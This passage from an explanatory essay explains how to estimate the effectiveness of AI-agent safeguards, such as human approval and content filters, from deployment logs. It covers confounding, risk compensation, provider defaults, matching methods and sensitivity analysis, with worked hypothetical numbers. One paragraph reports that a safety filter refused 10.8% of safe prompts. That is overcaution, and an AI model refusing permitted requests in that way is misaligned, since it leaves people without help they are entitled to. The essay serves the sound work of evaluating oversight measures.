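*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) documents this process in unusual detail. The study covers six weeks in a private repository of notes and scripts for job applications, language study and personal administration, which three AI agent tools edited every day. The owner made it a rule to log each repeatable failure with the fix and the reason for it. The log lists 118 failures. The fix was only a correction to the affected document or record in 57 cases, a new or revised written rule for the agents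 in 23, and code in 38, such as a check that rejects a faulty edit or a script that blocks dangerous commands. The study also cites a survey by Cai and colleagues in which 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct AI errors.

An ordinary deployment log would show when a new check first ran, but not the failure that prompted it. Even this ledger omits minor mistakes that the owner corrected in conversation with an agent.

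When developers switch on a safeguard after an incident, comparing their agents with the rest makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, because a past incident is a sign of a hazard that nobody recorded. Suppose there are 20,000 agents, half with a 5% chance of an incident each month and half with a 1% chance. In the first month, 600 agents have an incident, 500 of them from the riskier half, and their developers all switch on a safeguard. In the second month, those 600 would have 26 incidents without the safeguard, a rate of 4.3%, while the other 19,400 have 574, a rate of 3.0%. A safeguard that halves the risk would therefore show a ratio of 0.73 between the two groups' rates, instead of 0.5.

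Comparing the 600 agents with their own previous month produces a much larger error in the opposite direction. Even a useless safeguard would appear to cut their incidents from 600 to 26, because developers adopted it right after a month in which all of them had an incident.

Matching on past incidents could help if some developers who had an incident did not adopt the safeguard. In this example they all did, so the analyst has no unprotected agents to match with theirs. In practice, the incident may also be missing from the logs because it happened during a trial or before logging began.

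Failures may also stop for reasons unrelated to the fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five of the failures in copies of the repository, with and without their fixes, running each version three times on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent completed four of the five tasks. In one, it left out-of-date counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix and in neither of the two completed runs with it. In the other three, the original failure never appeared, even without the fix. The newer model may have stopped making those mistakes, or the reconstructed tasks may have lacked whatever caused them, and three runs are too few to show that a failure no longer occurs. Still, someone comparing failures before and after each of those three fixes could credit the fix with preventing a failure that no longer occurred anyway.

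Developers also have to notice an incident before they can react to it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 35 of the 118 failures on one day, when two full audits of the documentation ran. If the developers who search hardest for failures also add safeguards, surveillance bias pushes the ratio up again.

### Safeguards that cost too much for demanding work

In the cases so far, the hazardous deployments have been the ones that get the safeguard, but the drawbacks of safeguards can reverse this pattern. Of the 35 developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that measures against risk added engineering work, and 12 said that they reduced the agent's performance. Nine mentioned time pressure, and six mentioned the cost of extra computation. One developer said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

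Filters also refuse some safe requests. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put a filter in front of a small language model and sent it 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones. The share of harmful prompts that received an answer fell from 73.2% to 2.4%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A version with two levels of checking refused only 4.0% of the safe prompts but let through 5.6% of the harmful ones. False refusals matter most to services whose ordinary requests resemble dangerous ones, such as an assistant for security researchers, and these services may also have the most incidents.

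Approving each action takes time, and the delays add up over a long task. In Anthropic's sample of calls from its public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on high-complexity tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds. Anthropic suggests two explanations for the gap. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence.

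For a rough estimate of the bias a gap of this size could cause, suppose a sample contains equal numbers of calls from minimal- and high-complexity tasks, and the high-complexity calls carry five times the risk of an incident. High-complexity calls would then make up 44% of the calls with human involvement and 72% of the calls without it. An analyst who ignored complexity would get a risk ratio of 0.71 for human involvement even if it had no effect.

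The analyst can remove that bias by matching on complexity if the log measures it well. Deadlines are harder to match on because the log would not show them. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". Hurried work may also go wrong more often for reasons unrelated to approval, such as vague instructions and skipped tests. A hurried session and an unhurried one with the same model, tools and number of steps would then differ in both supervision and risk.

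In a reversed version of the hypothetical example, the risks stay the same, but developers find the safeguard too slow for hazardous work. As a result, only 20% of protected deployments are hazardous, compared with 60% of unprotected ones.

| | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous deployments | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Other deployments | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Expected incidents without the safeguard | 100 + 80 = 180 | 300 + 40 = 340 |
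| Expected incidents with the safeguard | 50 + 40 = 90 | 150 + 20 = 170 |
| Incidents in the logs | 90 | 340 |

The observed ratio is 90/340, or 0.26, although the true ratio is still 0.5, so the safeguard appears to prevent about three quarters of the protected group's incidents when it actually prevents half. If the safeguard did nothing, the logs would contain 180 incidents against 340, a ratio of 0.53. Those same counts could come from two comparable groups and a safeguard that prevented almost half of the protected group's incidents.

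Overrating a useless safeguard is arguably more dangerous than underrating a working one. Underrating may lead a company to drop the safeguard, but people who trust a useless one may let agents do work that nobody would otherwise have allowed.

Users' experience makes the direction of the bias harder to predict. If complex tasks come mainly from experienced users who are good at spotting trouble, the calls without human involvement would be riskier because the work is harder, but safer because the supervisors are more capable. Anthropic cannot measure how long customers have used its public API, so its figures do not show which effect is stronger.

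### Defaults that nobody changed

Many safeguards are on or off because the provider chose a setting and the developer left it alone. These settings differ widely between providers. Microsoft automatically assigns a guardrail, its name for a set of filters, to models in its Foundry service, and only customers it has approved can turn the filters off. The standard configuration blocks material of medium or high severity in all four of its harm categories, according to Microsoft's instructions for content filters. In Google's Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, but some protections, such as those against content that endangers children, are always on, according to Google's guide *Safety settings*. On Amazon's Bedrock service, developers apply a guardrail by referring to it when they call a model, according to the AWS documentation. Cloudflare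 runs a gateway between applications and model providers, where developers can enable filtering and choose to flag or block each category of harmful content, as Liao describes in *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway*.

A Microsoft customer may therefore have the filter on without ever having opened the settings, while a Google customer must have switched it on, so we can infer much more about the Google customer from the setting. Google advises developers to adjust the filters only if their application consistently requires it. Those who follow the advice will tend to have riskier products, so the filter will look weaker than it is. At Microsoft, the unusual customers are those without the filters, who wanted them off and obtained permission. They may be studying harmful content, which would raise their incident rate, or have strong protections of their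 own, which would lower it.

An unchanged default can help a comparison, as when two similar shops have different settings only because one opened its account before the provider changed the default. Some research designs use such changes deliberately. Copied settings can help in a similar way, because the person who copies a file adopts someone else's choice without sharing the reasons for it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 10,008 public repositories with agent configurations and found a 10.1% prevalence of exact duplicates, after allowing for repositories that were themselves copies.

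Inattention can still bias the result, because developers who never look at the safeguard settings may neglect other precautions too. If the safeguard is off by default, these developers end up in the unprotected group and make the safeguard look better than it is. If it is on by default, the bias is reversed. Microsoft and Google have different defaults, so if their customers were pooled, protected deployments would mostly run on one company's platform and unprotected ones on the other's. Matching on the provider removes that difference, but each company's comparison is then between the minority of developers who changed the default and everyone else.

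Very few developers seem to write their own restrictions. UpGuard (2026), a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public repositories and found that only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action, while 22.2% let the agent delete files without asking. Developers usually keep these files private, so the sample may over-represent less careful developers. Many of the permissions build up during use. When a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to stop asking about them, and if the user accepts, it adds a permanent rule. The log might show when each rule was added, but not whether the user had thought it through or was just tired of being asked.

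The same setting can also mean different things at different times. When Anthropic published its figures in February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval with experience may come from users gradually changing a setting they had never chosen. According to Anthropic's current documentation, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user. Someone who approved actions manually in January may never have touched the settings, whereas manual approval under the new default probably reflects a choice by the user or their employer.

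Turning a safeguard off can also remove data that an analyst needs. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, the API returns no safety metadata when a Gemini filter is off. An analyst therefore couldn't match deployments on the provider's ratings of how harmful their traffic was, because the unprotected group would have no ratings. In Microsoft's system, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely overrides the one on its underlying model, so an analyst who reads only the model's setting may put the agent in the wrong group.

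### Riskier work because the safeguard is on

A developer who turns on approval may then let the agent handle larger refunds. The protected deployment is then more hazardous, as it would be if the developer had added approval in response to a hazard, but here the safeguard caused the increase. Economists and safety researchers call this risk compensation. An estimate of the safeguard's total effect should include it.

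The evidence for AI agents so far is self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three interviewees said they paid less attention to requests when the agent worked in such an environment. The study did not measure incidents, so it cannot show how much of the safeguards' protection people lost by granting permission more readily and paying less attention.

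In principle, developers could give up nearly all of the safety gain by taking on more hazardous work. Suppose 10,000 developers would assign 20% of their agents to hazardous work without the safeguard and 60% with it. At the same risks as before, they would have 180 incidents without the safeguard and 170 with it. These counts and their ratio, 0.94, match the original hypothetical example, but here 0.94 is the correct total effect. The safeguard halves the risk of each job, but developers offset almost all of that reduction by assigning more agents to hazardous work. They may be right to do so if the extra work is valuable, but an incident rate does not measure that value.

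An analyst who matched on how hazardous the work was after the safeguard was adopted would compare similar jobs and get 0.5. That figure suits a company that will keep its agents' duties fixed, but 0.94 is the better forecast for one that expects its staff to give agents more work once they feel protected.

Dates help distinguish risk compensation from a hazard that prompted adoption, but they can mislead. A shop might turn on approval on Monday and let its agent issue refunds on Tuesday. If the shop would never have allowed refunds without approval, the added risk is an effect of the safeguard. If it had already decided to allow refunds and turned on approval to prepare, the added risk is a confounder, even though it appears later in the log. The records would be identical in both cases, so the analyst would have to ask the developer whether the agent would have been allowed to issue refunds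 if approval had not been available.

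## How matching works, and what it cannot repair

When the log records a developer's reason for adopting a safeguard, an analyst can correct for it without asking anyone. Suppose developers decide whether to require approval mainly by whether an agent has production access (permission to change the live systems customers use), and the log records this access. Each deployment has the same exposure and at most one incident. Without approval, 4% of agents with production access have an incident, compared with 0.5% of other agents. Approval halves both risks.

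| | Protected | Unprotected | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With production access | 160 incidents in 8,000 | 80 incidents in 2,000 | 0.5 |
| Without production access | 5 incidents in 2,000 | 40 incidents in 8,000 | 0.5 |
| All deployments | 165 incidents in 10,000 | 120 incidents in 10,000 | 1.375 |

The crude risk ratio of 1.375 makes approval appear to raise the risk by more than a third. Matching recovers the risk ratio of 0.5 by comparing only deployments with the same access. This is simple arithmetic with a single yes-or-no covariate. Real logs contain dozens of covariates, so the analyst has to decide which ones to use, how similar two deployments must be, and what to do with those that have no similar deployment in the other group.

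### Covariates first, incidents last

In *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, Stuart divides matching into four steps: define how close two units are, form the matches, check them, and estimate the effect. The analyst should finish the first three without looking at the outcomes. *Propensity scores in the design of observational studies for causal effects* (Rosenbaum and Rubin, 2023) likewise defines a study's design as the work done before examining any outcomes. An analyst who can see the incidents while choosing covariates may keep adjusting the list until the safeguard looks good, perhaps without meaning to.

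The covariates should include everything that may affect both adoption and incidents. For an agent, these might be its tools, permissions, model, task, past traffic and past incidents, all measured before the day the safeguard was turned on. Stuart advises analysts to include covariates generously, because an irrelevant one slightly reduces precision, while omitting a confounder can cause a large bias. Some studies have matched on 50 or 100 covariates.

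An exception is a variable that affects adoption but has no other link to incidents, such as whether a shop opened its account before or after the provider changed the default. Matching on this variable discards pairs in which one shop adopted the safeguard and the other didn't because of the default, and leaves pairs that differ because a developer made a choice. This can worsen the bias from unrecorded reasons.

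### Measuring how alike two deployments are

Exact matching pairs two cases only if every covariate is the same, so it soon runs out of pairs. Stuart cites a 1947 study of 671 treated and 523 untreated individuals in which only 23 pairs had the same values on six categorical covariates.

Iacus, King and Porro (2012) set out a looser version, called coarsened exact matching, in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*. The analyst sorts each covariate into bins, such as refund limits below $100, from $100 to $1,000, and above $1,000. Deployments match if they fall into the same bin on every covariate. The analyst then discards any combination of bins that contains only protected or only unprotected deployments, and uses the original covariate values in the final analysis.

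Matching can fail when bins are too narrow or too wide. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, tested the method on simulated data sets of 5,000 units. At that size, a common automatic rule gives each continuous covariate 14 bins, so seven covariates produce more than 105 million combinations. Most units then have no match, and in Wan's simulations the estimates became erratic. Three bins per covariate leave only 2,187 combinations, but deployments in the same bin can then differ widely. If protected agents in the middle bin can refund $800 on average and unprotected ones $200, the comparison is still unfair. Collecting more data does not fix this, and Wan found that the leftover imbalance did not shrink towards zero as the sample grew from 2,500 to 12,500 units.

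Mahalanobis distance avoids bins by measuring how far apart two deployments are across all covariates at once:

d(i, j) = √[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)]

Here Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the two lists of covariates and S is their covariance matrix, which records how much each covariate varies and how they vary together. With one covariate, d is the difference between the two values, measured in standard deviations. With several, it also accounts for correlation between them. Suppose sessions and tool calls have a correlation of 0.9. A deployment that is one standard deviation above another on both is at a distance of 1.03, because busy agents usually have more of each. If it is one standard deviation above on sessions and one below on tool calls, the distance is 4.47, because that combination is unusual. According to Stuart, the measure can work well with fewer than eight covariates but does worse with many,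 or with covariates that are far from normally distributed.

### The propensity score

The propensity score replaces the whole list of covariates with one number, the probability e(X) that a deployment with record X has the safeguard on. Rosenbaum and Rubin proved in 1983 that this number is enough to balance the covariates:

X ⫫ Z | e(X)

A score of 0.6 means that 60% of deployments with the same covariates have the safeguard. This holds for every kind of deployment with that score, whatever its tools or customers. Knowing a deployment's covariates therefore gives no further clue to whether it is protected, and the protected and unprotected deployments at that score have the same mix of covariates. Two matched deployments may still look quite different, such as a coding agent at a small firm and a refund agent at a bank, but such differences cancel out over many pairs.

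Their second result concerns incidents. If adoption is as good as random among deployments with the same record, it is also as good as random among deployments with the same score. For Y(0), the outcome without the safeguard, the argument runs:

pr(Z = 1 | Y(0), e(X)) = E[pr(Z = 1 | Y(0), X) | Y(0), e(X)] = E[e(X) | Y(0), e(X)] = e(X)

The first step averages over all the records that share a score. The second replaces pr(Z = 1 | Y(0), X) with e(X), which is valid only if Y(0) has no bearing on adoption once X is known. If developers adopted the safeguard because of a hazard that X does not include, the second step fails. The theorem therefore shows that matching on the score can replace matching on the whole record, but it does not correct the bias from unrecorded reasons for adoption.

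The analyst has to estimate the score e, usually with logistic regression, which models the logit of e, log[e/(1 − e)], as a weighted sum of the covariates. A caliper is the largest difference in scores allowed within a pair. Stuart reports that Rosenbaum and Rubin generally suggested a caliper of 0.25 standard deviations of the logit, and Wan's simulations used 0.2.

In the example, the result depends on the caliper. Agents with production access have a score of 0.8 and the others 0.2. Suppose the analyst pairs every protected deployment with a different unprotected one and sets no caliper. Once the 2,000 unprotected agents with access are used up, the other 6,000 protected agents with access have to be paired with agents that lack it. All 20,000 deployments end up in the matched data, so the risk ratio is still 1.375, even though the analyst matched on the right covariate. *On the inconsistency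 of matching without replacement* (2019) warns that ordinary confidence intervals do not capture the bias from using each comparison unit only once, and calls them "dangerously misleading" in that setting.

A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations rules out pairing an agent that has production access with one that doesn't, because their logits differ by ten times that amount. Matching produces 4,000 pairs, and both agents have production access in half of them and neither does in the other half. The expected number of incidents is 45 among the protected agents and 90 among the unprotected ones, a ratio of 0.5.

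The analyst can also keep all the protected deployments by using some unprotected ones more than once. An equivalent method gives each unprotected deployment a weight of e/(1 − e), which is 4 for agents with production access and 0.25 for the rest. The weighted number of unprotected incidents is 4 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 330, and 165/330 is again 0.5. But each incident among the 2,000 unprotected agents with production access now counts four times, so chance variation in that group affects the result more.

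### King and Nielsen's objection

Propensity scores are the most popular basis for matching, but King and Nielsen (2019) argue in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching* that analysts should match on something else. They accept the theorem behind propensity scores but object that matching on the score imitates an experiment that assigns treatment by coin flip. That experiment balances covariates only on average, so the groups can differ substantially in any single run. Matching on the covariates themselves imitates a better experiment, which first pairs similar units and then flips a coin within each pair.

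They also found that a stricter caliper can make the groups less balanced. Once the scores within each remaining pair are nearly equal, dropping the pair with the largest gap amounts to dropping data at random. For example, if there are two protected deployments, one with production access and one without, and two unprotected deployments with the same mix, the groups are perfectly balanced on access. If the analyst deletes one deployment from each group at random, the remaining two will differ in access half the time.

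To measure the damage, King and Nielsen simulated data with two covariates and fitted 512 regression models to each matched data set. As they tightened the caliper in propensity score matching, the spread between the models' estimates first fell and then rose sharply. So did the largest estimate, which they took as the one a researcher would report if they chose the most favourable result. With Mahalanobis matching, both kept falling. They found the same pattern in real data. In a survey of 3,141 people about civic education in Kenya, matching on the propensity score left the covariates less balanced than before matching.

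Wan (2024), in *Propensity Score Matching*, replies that the growing imbalance is due to chance and so does not bias the estimate. King and Nielsen's distance measures are always positive, so they rise whenever the sample shrinks, just as small randomised trials tend to have larger chance differences between groups than large ones. Wan simulated 5,000 data sets and kept the sign of each difference. The average difference in a covariate fell to about zero at a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations and stayed there at stricter settings. He also objects to using the largest of 512 estimates, because doing so would bias the result of a randomised trial too.

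*On the inconsistency of matching without replacement* gives a different reply. The propensity score is the coarsest summary that still balances the covariates. Matching on anything finer, including the covariates themselves, makes it harder to find enough partners, which worsens the bias from using each partner only once.

Wan is right that chance imbalance averages out over many data sets, but an analyst of deployment logs usually has just one, and chance imbalance in that one can still mislead. Wan's later comparison with coarsened exact matching also favoured the propensity score, because he estimated the score with a correctly specified model. He acknowledges earlier research in which the score did worse than coarsened exact matching when the model was wrong. A reasonable compromise is to match exactly on the few covariates most closely tied to incidents, such as production access, use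 the score for the rest, stop tightening the caliper once the groups are balanced, and choose the outcome model in advance. King and Nielsen would still prefer direct matching, and they warn that further pruning starts to do harm sooner after an exact first step. The dispute has little bearing on unrecorded developer choices, because both sides assume that X contains every confounder.

### Checking balance

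The usual check is the standardised mean difference, which the analyst calculates for each covariate before and after matching:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √[(s₁² + s₀²)/2]

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the covariate's averages in the protected and unprotected groups, and s₁² and s₀² are its variances. In the example, 80% of protected deployments have production access and 20% of unprotected ones do. Both variances are 0.16, so d is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After matching, d is 0. By a common rule of thumb, values between −0.1 and 0.1 are acceptable. Stuart cites a looser limit of 0.25 for studies that later adjust by regression. Stuart also recommends checking squares and combinations of covariates, because two groups can have the same averages for broad permissions and heavy traffic but differ in the share of deployments that have both.

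Significance tests are a poor way to check whether matched groups are alike. Discarding data at random makes a difference less statistically significant without making the groups any more alike, and in a log of millions of sessions, even trivial differences are significant.

Even when matched groups pass the check, small remaining differences in the recorded covariates can make the confidence intervals unreliable. In the simulations in *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), average differences after matching were below 0.035 for all five covariates, yet the confidence intervals contained the true effect less often than they should have. The pairs were matched closely but not exactly, and the usual calculation treated the two members of each pair as equally likely to have received the treatment.

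### Estimating a ratio from few incidents

For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst can take the difference or ratio of the proportions with an incident in the two matched groups, as *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* describes. This is hard to do separately for each kind of deployment when incidents are rare. If 285 incidents are spread over 500 combinations of task, model and permissions, many combinations will have no incidents in one or both groups, so their ratios will be zero, infinite or undefined.

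The Mantel–Haenszel estimate gets around this by adding up before it divides:

RR = Σᵢ (aᵢ n₀ᵢ / Nᵢ) / Σᵢ (cᵢ n₁ᵢ / Nᵢ)

In each group i of similar deployments, aᵢ of the n₁ᵢ protected deployments and cᵢ of the n₀ᵢ unprotected ones had an incident, and Nᵢ is the total number of deployments. The estimate is the sum of aᵢn₀ᵢ/Nᵢ over all groups divided by the sum of cᵢn₁ᵢ/Nᵢ. Agents with production access add 160 × 2,000/10,000 = 32 to the first sum and 80 × 8,000/10,000 = 64 to the second. The others add 4 and 8, so the estimate is 36/72, or 0.5. A group with no incidents adds nothing to either sum, and a group with incidents on only one side can be included without adjustment.

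The formula assumes that the safeguard's ratio is about the same in every group. If approval works much better for some tasks than for others, Mantel–Haenszel still gives an average, but it doesn't weight the groups by their share of the protected deployments. In that case, the weighted calculation that gave 165/330 is a better guide to the safeguard's effect on those deployments.

In paired data, the informative pairs are the discordant ones, in which exactly one member had an incident. Of the 4,000 pairs in the example, about 43 would have an incident only on the protected side and 88 only on the unprotected side. The ratio of these counts, 0.49, is an odds ratio, which is nearly equal to the risk ratio when incidents are rare. The standard error of its logarithm is √(1/43 + 1/88), or about 0.19, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.70. The 3,870 or so pairs in which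 nothing happened do not enter the calculation, so an estimate based on a dozen incidents is very imprecise even if the log is huge.

### What a balance table leaves out

A balance table has a row for each covariate the analyst recorded. In the earlier example with the hidden hazard, all 20,000 deployments had identical records, so every row would show a difference of 0. The hazard was present in 60% of protected deployments and 20% of unprotected ones, so a row for it would show a difference of 0.89, nearly nine times the usual limit.

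Matching reduces hidden differences between the groups to the extent that they correlate with recorded ones. If hazardous deployments tend to have broader permissions, matching on permissions makes the groups more alike in hazard too. Stuart argues that this makes the assumption of no hidden confounders more reasonable than it first sounds. But matching on permissions doesn't remove differences in the part of the hazard that permissions don't predict, and a developer who has tested an agent often knows about that part.

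Matched pairs can also help an analyst find missing covariates. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) describes a study whose records included too many free-text notes to read in full, so the researchers read the notes for a few closely matched pairs and looked for differences that the covariates had missed. These notes suggested two new covariates, which the researchers extracted from all the notes by searching for keywords. Matching on these as well raised the estimate slightly and left the confidence interval much the same. For AI agents, the analyst could read the system prompts of a few dozen pairs to look for why one developer wanted approval and the other did not. A mention of an audit or a past accident would suggest a covariate to extract. The analyst will not find the reason this way if the developer never wrote it down.

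### Covariates that a language model infers from prompts

Keyword searches are crude. A language model could instead read every prompt and record the task, the stakes and the apparent permissions. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review of such methods, lists the choices involved: how to turn text into numbers, how to measure the distance between two texts, and which matching algorithm to use. Estimates can be sensitive to these choices, but the extra detail may still be useful. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) matched patients on their notes within propensity-score calipers and got a slightly larger effective sample than matching on the scores alone, though the difference was not significant.

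Errors in an inferred covariate leave part of the bias in place. Suppose the log does not record production access, and a language model infers it from prompts with 90% accuracy for both kinds of agent. Matching on the model's label gives:

| | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "production access" | 7,400, of which 7,200 really have it | 2,600, of which 1,800 really have it |
| Labelled "no production access" | 2,600, of which 800 really have it | 7,400, of which 200 really have it |

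Nearly all the protected agents labelled as having access do have it, compared with only 69% of the unprotected ones. Among unprotected agents, the incident rate is 2.9% for those labelled as having access and 0.6% for those labelled as not having it. Applying these rates to the protected group gives an estimate of 232 incidents without approval, but the true figure is 330. The matched ratio is therefore 165/232, or 0.71, which is much better than the crude 1.375 but still understates the benefit by over 40%. The balance table would show no difference because it compares the labels, not actual access. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) makes the more general point that matching on a propensity score built from text is usually biased when the text only reflects a confounder that nobody observed directly.

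In a randomised trial, random assignment removes confounding, so covariates only make the estimate more precise. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses language models to create such covariates from text, with a method that keeps the estimate unbiased even if the model is inaccurate. A matched comparison has no random assignment, so it relies on the covariates to remove the confounding.

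*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) makes a more ambitious proposal. It prompts models to suggest confounders missing from the data, generate values for them and test whether the result removes the confounding. It reports good results across several data sets and models. The method could help when the text contains clues that no existing covariate captures. But if a model predicts a shop's hazard from its recorded task, size and tools, two shops with the same record get the same prediction, or predictions that differ only by chance. Matching on the prediction then adds nothing to matching on the record, however much general information about shops the model was trained on.

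### When every risky deployment is protected

If company policy had required approval for all production access, the 2,000 unprotected agents with access would not have existed. The analyst could still compare agents without access and would find a ratio of 0.5, based on 5 incidents in 2,000 protected agents and 40 in 8,000 unprotected ones. But the other 160 of the 165 protected incidents involved agents with access, and there would be no unprotected agents to compare them with. The data would be consistent with approval preventing nine tenths of incidents among those agents or none. A regression would still produce an estimate for them by extrapolating from the agents without access, and its standard output would not show that it had done so. Matching exposes this gap, which Stuart counts as an advantage of the method.

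A few exceptions to the policy may be worse than none. If just 20 unprotected agents had production access, each would have to represent 400 protected ones. At a 4% risk, there is a 44% chance that none has an incident. The estimated ratio would then be 165/10, or 16.5, and approval would appear to make incidents far more common. With one incident among the 20, the ratio would be 165/410, or 0.40, and with two it would be 0.20. The 20 exceptions may also be unusual in ways not recorded in the log, since somebody had to be persuaded to grant them.

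Analysts often respond by dropping the deployments that have no good match, so the estimate covers only the deployments that remain. The caliper in the worked example removed 6,000 protected agents with production access, which lowered the share of protected agents with access from 80% to 50%. The ratio stayed at 0.5 only because approval works equally well for both kinds of agent. The absolute benefit fell from 16.5 incidents prevented per 1,000 protected deployments to about 11. King and Nielsen accept an estimate for the units that can be matched, provided the analyst describes that group carefully. A company deciding where to require approval can act on a description such as "protected agents without production access", and Stuart recommends rules of that kind where many units are dropped. A description based on a propensity score, such as "protected agents with a propensity score below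 0.93", is of little use for that decision.

### Covariates that the safeguard itself changed

If the safeguard changes a covariate, as it may change session length, matching on that covariate can hide the safeguard's whole benefit. Suppose staff must approve each destructive command, and they reject half, so agents run 10 a month instead of 20. If each command that runs has the same small chance of causing an incident, approval halves the risk. But an analyst who matches on the number of destructive commands run will pair a protected agent that ran 10 with an unprotected agent that also ran 10. Both have the same risk, so the matched risk ratio is 1 and approval appears to have no effect.

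The balance table would look better with this covariate than without it. The groups would differ greatly in the number of commands before matching, and an analyst who did not check the dates might mistake that number for a confounder.

### Safeguards that differ under one name

"On" must mean the same thing in every deployment, a condition Wan calls the absence of hidden versions of a treatment. This matters most when a company acts on the estimate. Suppose half of the protected deployments require a person to read each command, which cuts incidents by 80%, while the other half approve commands automatically if nobody answers within a minute, which cuts them by 20%. If the two halves would have equal risk without the safeguard, the matched ratio is 0.5, which is correct for the mixture in use. But a platform that made the automatic version compulsory because of this estimate would prevent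 only 20% of incidents in similar deployments, not the 50% it expected.

Balance tables compare covariates, so they don't show differences between versions of the safeguard. If the log records the timeout setting, the analyst can match and estimate the effect of each version separately. This requires more data, and the estimates may also be confounded, because developers who choose the automatic version may be those whose staff are too busy to answer.

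### Attackers who move to unprotected deployments

One deployment's safeguard can also affect another's incidents. Rosenbaum and Rubin gave the example of units that compete for resources. Agents that share a team of human approvers compete for the team's time, and each additional protected agent leaves less of it for the others.

Attackers can create a stronger dependence. Suppose 200 attackers each choose a deployment at random, 100 in the protected group and 100 in the unprotected one, and succeed unless a filter stops them. The filter stops half of the attacks on protected deployments, and the 50 attackers it stops all move to unprotected deployments and succeed there. The protected group has 50 incidents and the unprotected group has 150, for a ratio of 0.33. Without the filter, each group would have had 100. The filter halved the risk for the deployments that use it, but the total number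 of incidents is still 200.

Making the filter compulsory would reduce incidents by much less than the ratio of 0.33 suggests. If every deployment had the filter and each attacker tried once more after a failure, 100 would succeed at the first attempt and 50 at the second. The total of 150 is 0.75 of the original 200. Closer matching may increase the error, because an attacker who fails against one shop is likely to try another with the same software and kind of agent, which is also the shop a good matching algorithm would choose for comparison.

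Dependence between deployments can also make a safeguard look less effective than it is. If protected deployments report attackers to the provider and the provider then blocks them everywhere, unprotected deployments also become safer, and the difference between the groups shrinks. To detect either effect, the analyst would have to compare whole sets of deployments, such as separate platforms or regions, where the deployments within each set share the same attackers and the sets have different adoption rates.

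## How large the bias from an unrecorded choice can be

An analyst cannot match deployments on a reason that nobody logged, but can calculate how much that reason could distort the result. In the first hypothetical example, the observed risk ratio was 0.94 but the true one was 0.5, because developers had put the safeguard on the more hazardous deployments. An analyst who does not know this can calculate how common and how dangerous a hidden hazard would have to be to produce an error that large, then judge whether developers might have known of such a hazard. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. It does not remove the bias, and its conclusion depends on the analyst's judgement.

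### The bias factor for a yes-or-no hazard

Take deployments that all have the same record, some hazardous and some not. Without the safeguard, an ordinary deployment has an incident risk of r, and a hazardous one has a risk of a × r. If a share p₁ of the protected group is hazardous, that group's average risk without the safeguard is

(1 − p₁)r + p₁ar = r[1 + (a − 1)p₁]

The same formula holds for the unprotected group, with its own share p₀. Dividing one by the other cancels r and leaves the factor by which the hazard distorts the risk ratio:

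bias factor = [1 + (a − 1)p₁] / [1 + (a − 1)p₀]

In the example, a is 5, p₁ is 0.6 and p₀ is 0.2, so the factor is 3.4/1.8, or 1.89, as before. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, attribute a formula of this form to Schlesselman, who assumed that the hazard multiplies the risk equally with and without the treatment. An analyst estimating only the effect on the protected does not need that assumption, because the formula then uses only risks without the safeguard.

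| Hazardous share, protected | Hazardous share, unprotected | Hazard multiplies risk by | Bias factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2 | 1.33 |
| 60% | 20% | 5 | 1.89 |
| 60% | 20% | 100 | 2.90 |
| 3% | 1% | 5 | 1.08 |
| 3% | 1% | 100 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 60% | 5 | 0.53 |

A rare hazard biases the comparison only slightly unless it greatly increases the risk of an incident. Suppose 3% of protected agents and 1% of unprotected ones can delete a live database. If that access makes an incident five times as likely, the ratio of incident rates is off by 8%. If it makes an incident a hundred times as likely, the ratio nearly doubles.

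### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In the first five rows of the table, the hazard is three times as common in the protected group, and the bias factor never reaches 3. A well-known argument about smoking uses this limit. In the 1950s, several studies found that smokers were far more likely than non-smokers to develop lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that genes might influence both smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that a gene could explain the whole association only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which most experts considered implausible. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, calls this arguably the most successful application of sensitivity analysis.

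If smoking had no effect, the bias factor would have to equal the whole observed ratio. But whenever p₁ is larger than p₀,

[1 + (a − 1)p₁] / [1 + (a − 1)p₀] < p₁/p₀

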